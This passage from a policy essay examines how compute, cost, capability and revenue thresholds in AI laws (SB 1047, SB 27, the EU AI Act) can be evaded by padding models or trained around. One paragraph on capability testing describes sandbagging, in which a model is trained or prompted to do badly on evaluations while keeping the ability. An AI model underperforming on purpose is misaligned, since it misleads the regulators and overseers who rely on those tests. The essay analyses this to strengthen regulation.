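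Separate thresholds for cost and compute would work differently from the two tests in California's vetoed SB 1047, which covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million. Dean Ball's 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that the added cost test effectively raised the compute threshold as computing became cheaper. On the Commission's assumptions about speed and utilisation, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million at two dollars per H100-hour. Erben's group reports that a dollar buys roughly 1.35 times as much compute each year. At that rate, $100 million would buy about 2.2 × 10^26 operations after three years, so a model trained with twice the stated compute threshold would not be covered.

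With independent thresholds, exceeding either the compute threshold or the cost threshold is enough to trigger regulation. The compute threshold stays where it is, and the cost threshold can catch a company that spends heavily on data, staff and experiments to make a smaller final training run more effective. The main objection is that nobody has settled which costs belong to one model when, for example, a researcher's salary may support work on five.

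### A different count for relative thresholds

A definition can fairly safely count padding toward a fixed threshold. Under the European one-third rule, however, the original model's count should exclude padding, because a higher count gives anyone who modifies the model a larger allowance.

The regulator would also have to exclude padding from the modification's compute. Suppose the original model still contains its 100 billion frozen random parameters, and another company trains the whole model on 5 trillion more tokens. That takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP counted for the original. If the regulator removed padding only from the original's count, the share would rise to 56 percent, and that company would become a provider even though it had done nothing unusual.

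An illustrative rule would be to "calculate both amounts from the design of the released model". When both companies train the whole model, its size P cancels out:

(6 × P × D_modification) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_modification / D_original

The D terms are training token counts, so the regulator would only have to compare those. In the earlier case where a developer merged its redundant layers before release, the modification would use 44 percent as many tokens as the original training, whereas it would use only 27 percent of the inflated compute. The modifier would therefore become a provider even if the regulator never discovered the padding. This rule would need adjusting for adapters and reinforcement learning, and an original developer could still inflate the token count by training on repeated text with negligible updates.

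The Commission's present rule for combined models may allow a trick that needs no new training. The guidelines say that a developer who builds existing parameters into a model should include the compute used to train them. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its developer copies parameters from Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25, into experts that the model never uses. Under a literal reading of the guidelines, the original's count would rise to 6.8 × 10^25, and a modifier's allowance would rise from 1 × 10^25 to about 2.3 × 10^25. The original was already above the systemic-risk threshold, so its developer would take on no additional set of duties.

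The Commission could refuse to accept that count, since its one-third figure is only indicative. Erben's group would use the compute of the largest contributing model instead of the sum, but this would still raise the count to 3.8 × 10^25. Comparing tokens would defeat the trick, provided the regulator counted only those used to train the original model.

A threshold tied to the largest training run is harder to protect from padding, because there is no second run in which the padding could cancel out. The regulator would have to estimate, as under the lapsed American export rule, how much compute an efficient developer would need to match the largest model's performance, which requires a capability test.

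### Testing what models can do

Rewording the definitions can't make compute a measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that a simple sum of pretraining and later training compute could become a steadily worse proxy, because an operation spent on later training may add more capability than one spent on pretraining. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on measuring compute says that thresholds based more directly on capabilities would be preferable.

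Padding has little or no effect on a well-designed capability test. Such a test can also catch an efficient model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The strongest argument against using it as a legal trigger is that developers can train or prompt a model to do badly on the test while keeping the underlying ability, a practice known as sandbagging. Erben and colleagues add that the model a regulator tests may not be the one the company deploys.

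Testing also requires some way to narrow down the models first. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of compute thresholds, argued that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would burden start-ups with thousands of mostly pointless evaluations. Like Heim and Koessler, it proposed using compute to choose which models to test. After McCandlish's disclosure, the compute threshold for testing would have to be lower than 10^26.

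The timing of tests also matters, because a law that required them only before release could miss months of internal use. In December 2026, Anthropic published capability scores for three unreleased models dated August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above the company's best released model.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common limit on pretraining loss that would apply until laboratories can monitor and understand their models well enough, 机器之心 reports. If the 2021 frozen-parameter result holds for large models, random padding would hardly affect pretraining loss. But laboratories would need to use the same secret test text, so that none could train for it, and the limit would still miss gains from reinforcement learning.

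An early draft of SB 1047 tried to combine compute with capability. It included models trained with enough compute to be expected to perform at least as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", as quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). That might have covered the efficient Claude models of 2026. But Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above 10^26 operations at the end of 2024, so officials would have had to guess how well such a model would have performed. Transformer called this kind of clause "a bit of a fudge", though one that is sometimes necessary in a fast-moving industry.

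### Letting a regulator decide

The European Commission can already designate a model as posing systemic risk without relying on a numerical trigger, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This is the best protection against an unexpected training method, because officials can respond to what a model does without first amending a definition. It also makes padding largely irrelevant, because the Commission can designate a model regardless of its parameter count.

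The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. According to the European Commission, the provider can request a reassessment only after six months and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. A mistaken designation could therefore be expensive. The Commission also has to notice the model and have staff available to examine it. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began.

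Discretion is risky when regulators don't state their criteria. ARI (2026), the advocacy group that criticised SB 53, says that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier model releases "based on unspecified criteria". A developer can't prepare for such a decision or easily show that it was wrong. The European law at least lists what the Commission must consider. Requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal would make designation fairer and keep it flexible.

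### Regulating large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A company's security, internal testing and treatment of unreleased models affect everything it builds. Accountants already measure its revenue, and neither padding a model nor training it more efficiently will bring a company with $600 million in revenue below a $500 million threshold.

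The revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois use only part of this idea, because the developer must also have trained a model above 10^26 operations. The Center for Data Innovation reports that a bipartisan House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would adopt the same compute definition. A company could earn billions from efficient models and remain outside these laws. Anthropic's proposal to use a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers would make that much less likely.

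The strongest objection to developer-based rules is that a small company can have a dangerous model. Training the distilled student in the earlier example would cost about $2.7 million at two dollars per H100-hour, and a company with no revenue could raise that. A new laboratory with rich investors could train a much larger model before selling anything.

A spending test deals with the rich laboratory but not the cheap student. California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous 12 months and had trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that this spending includes compute and staff pay. The bill would limit how much of their compute these developers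 could use for frontier research and development, and delay their use of new models to automate that work.

The $1 billion spending threshold is high. A developer that spent $900 million, all on chips at $2 an hour, could perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP and still not be covered by the bill. Companies might also split their research among affiliates, so the law would have to add together the spending of firms under common control. But the compute count would matter very little, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million at the same price, roughly 1 percent of the spending threshold. A company large enough to be covered would almost certainly have trained such a model, with or without padding.
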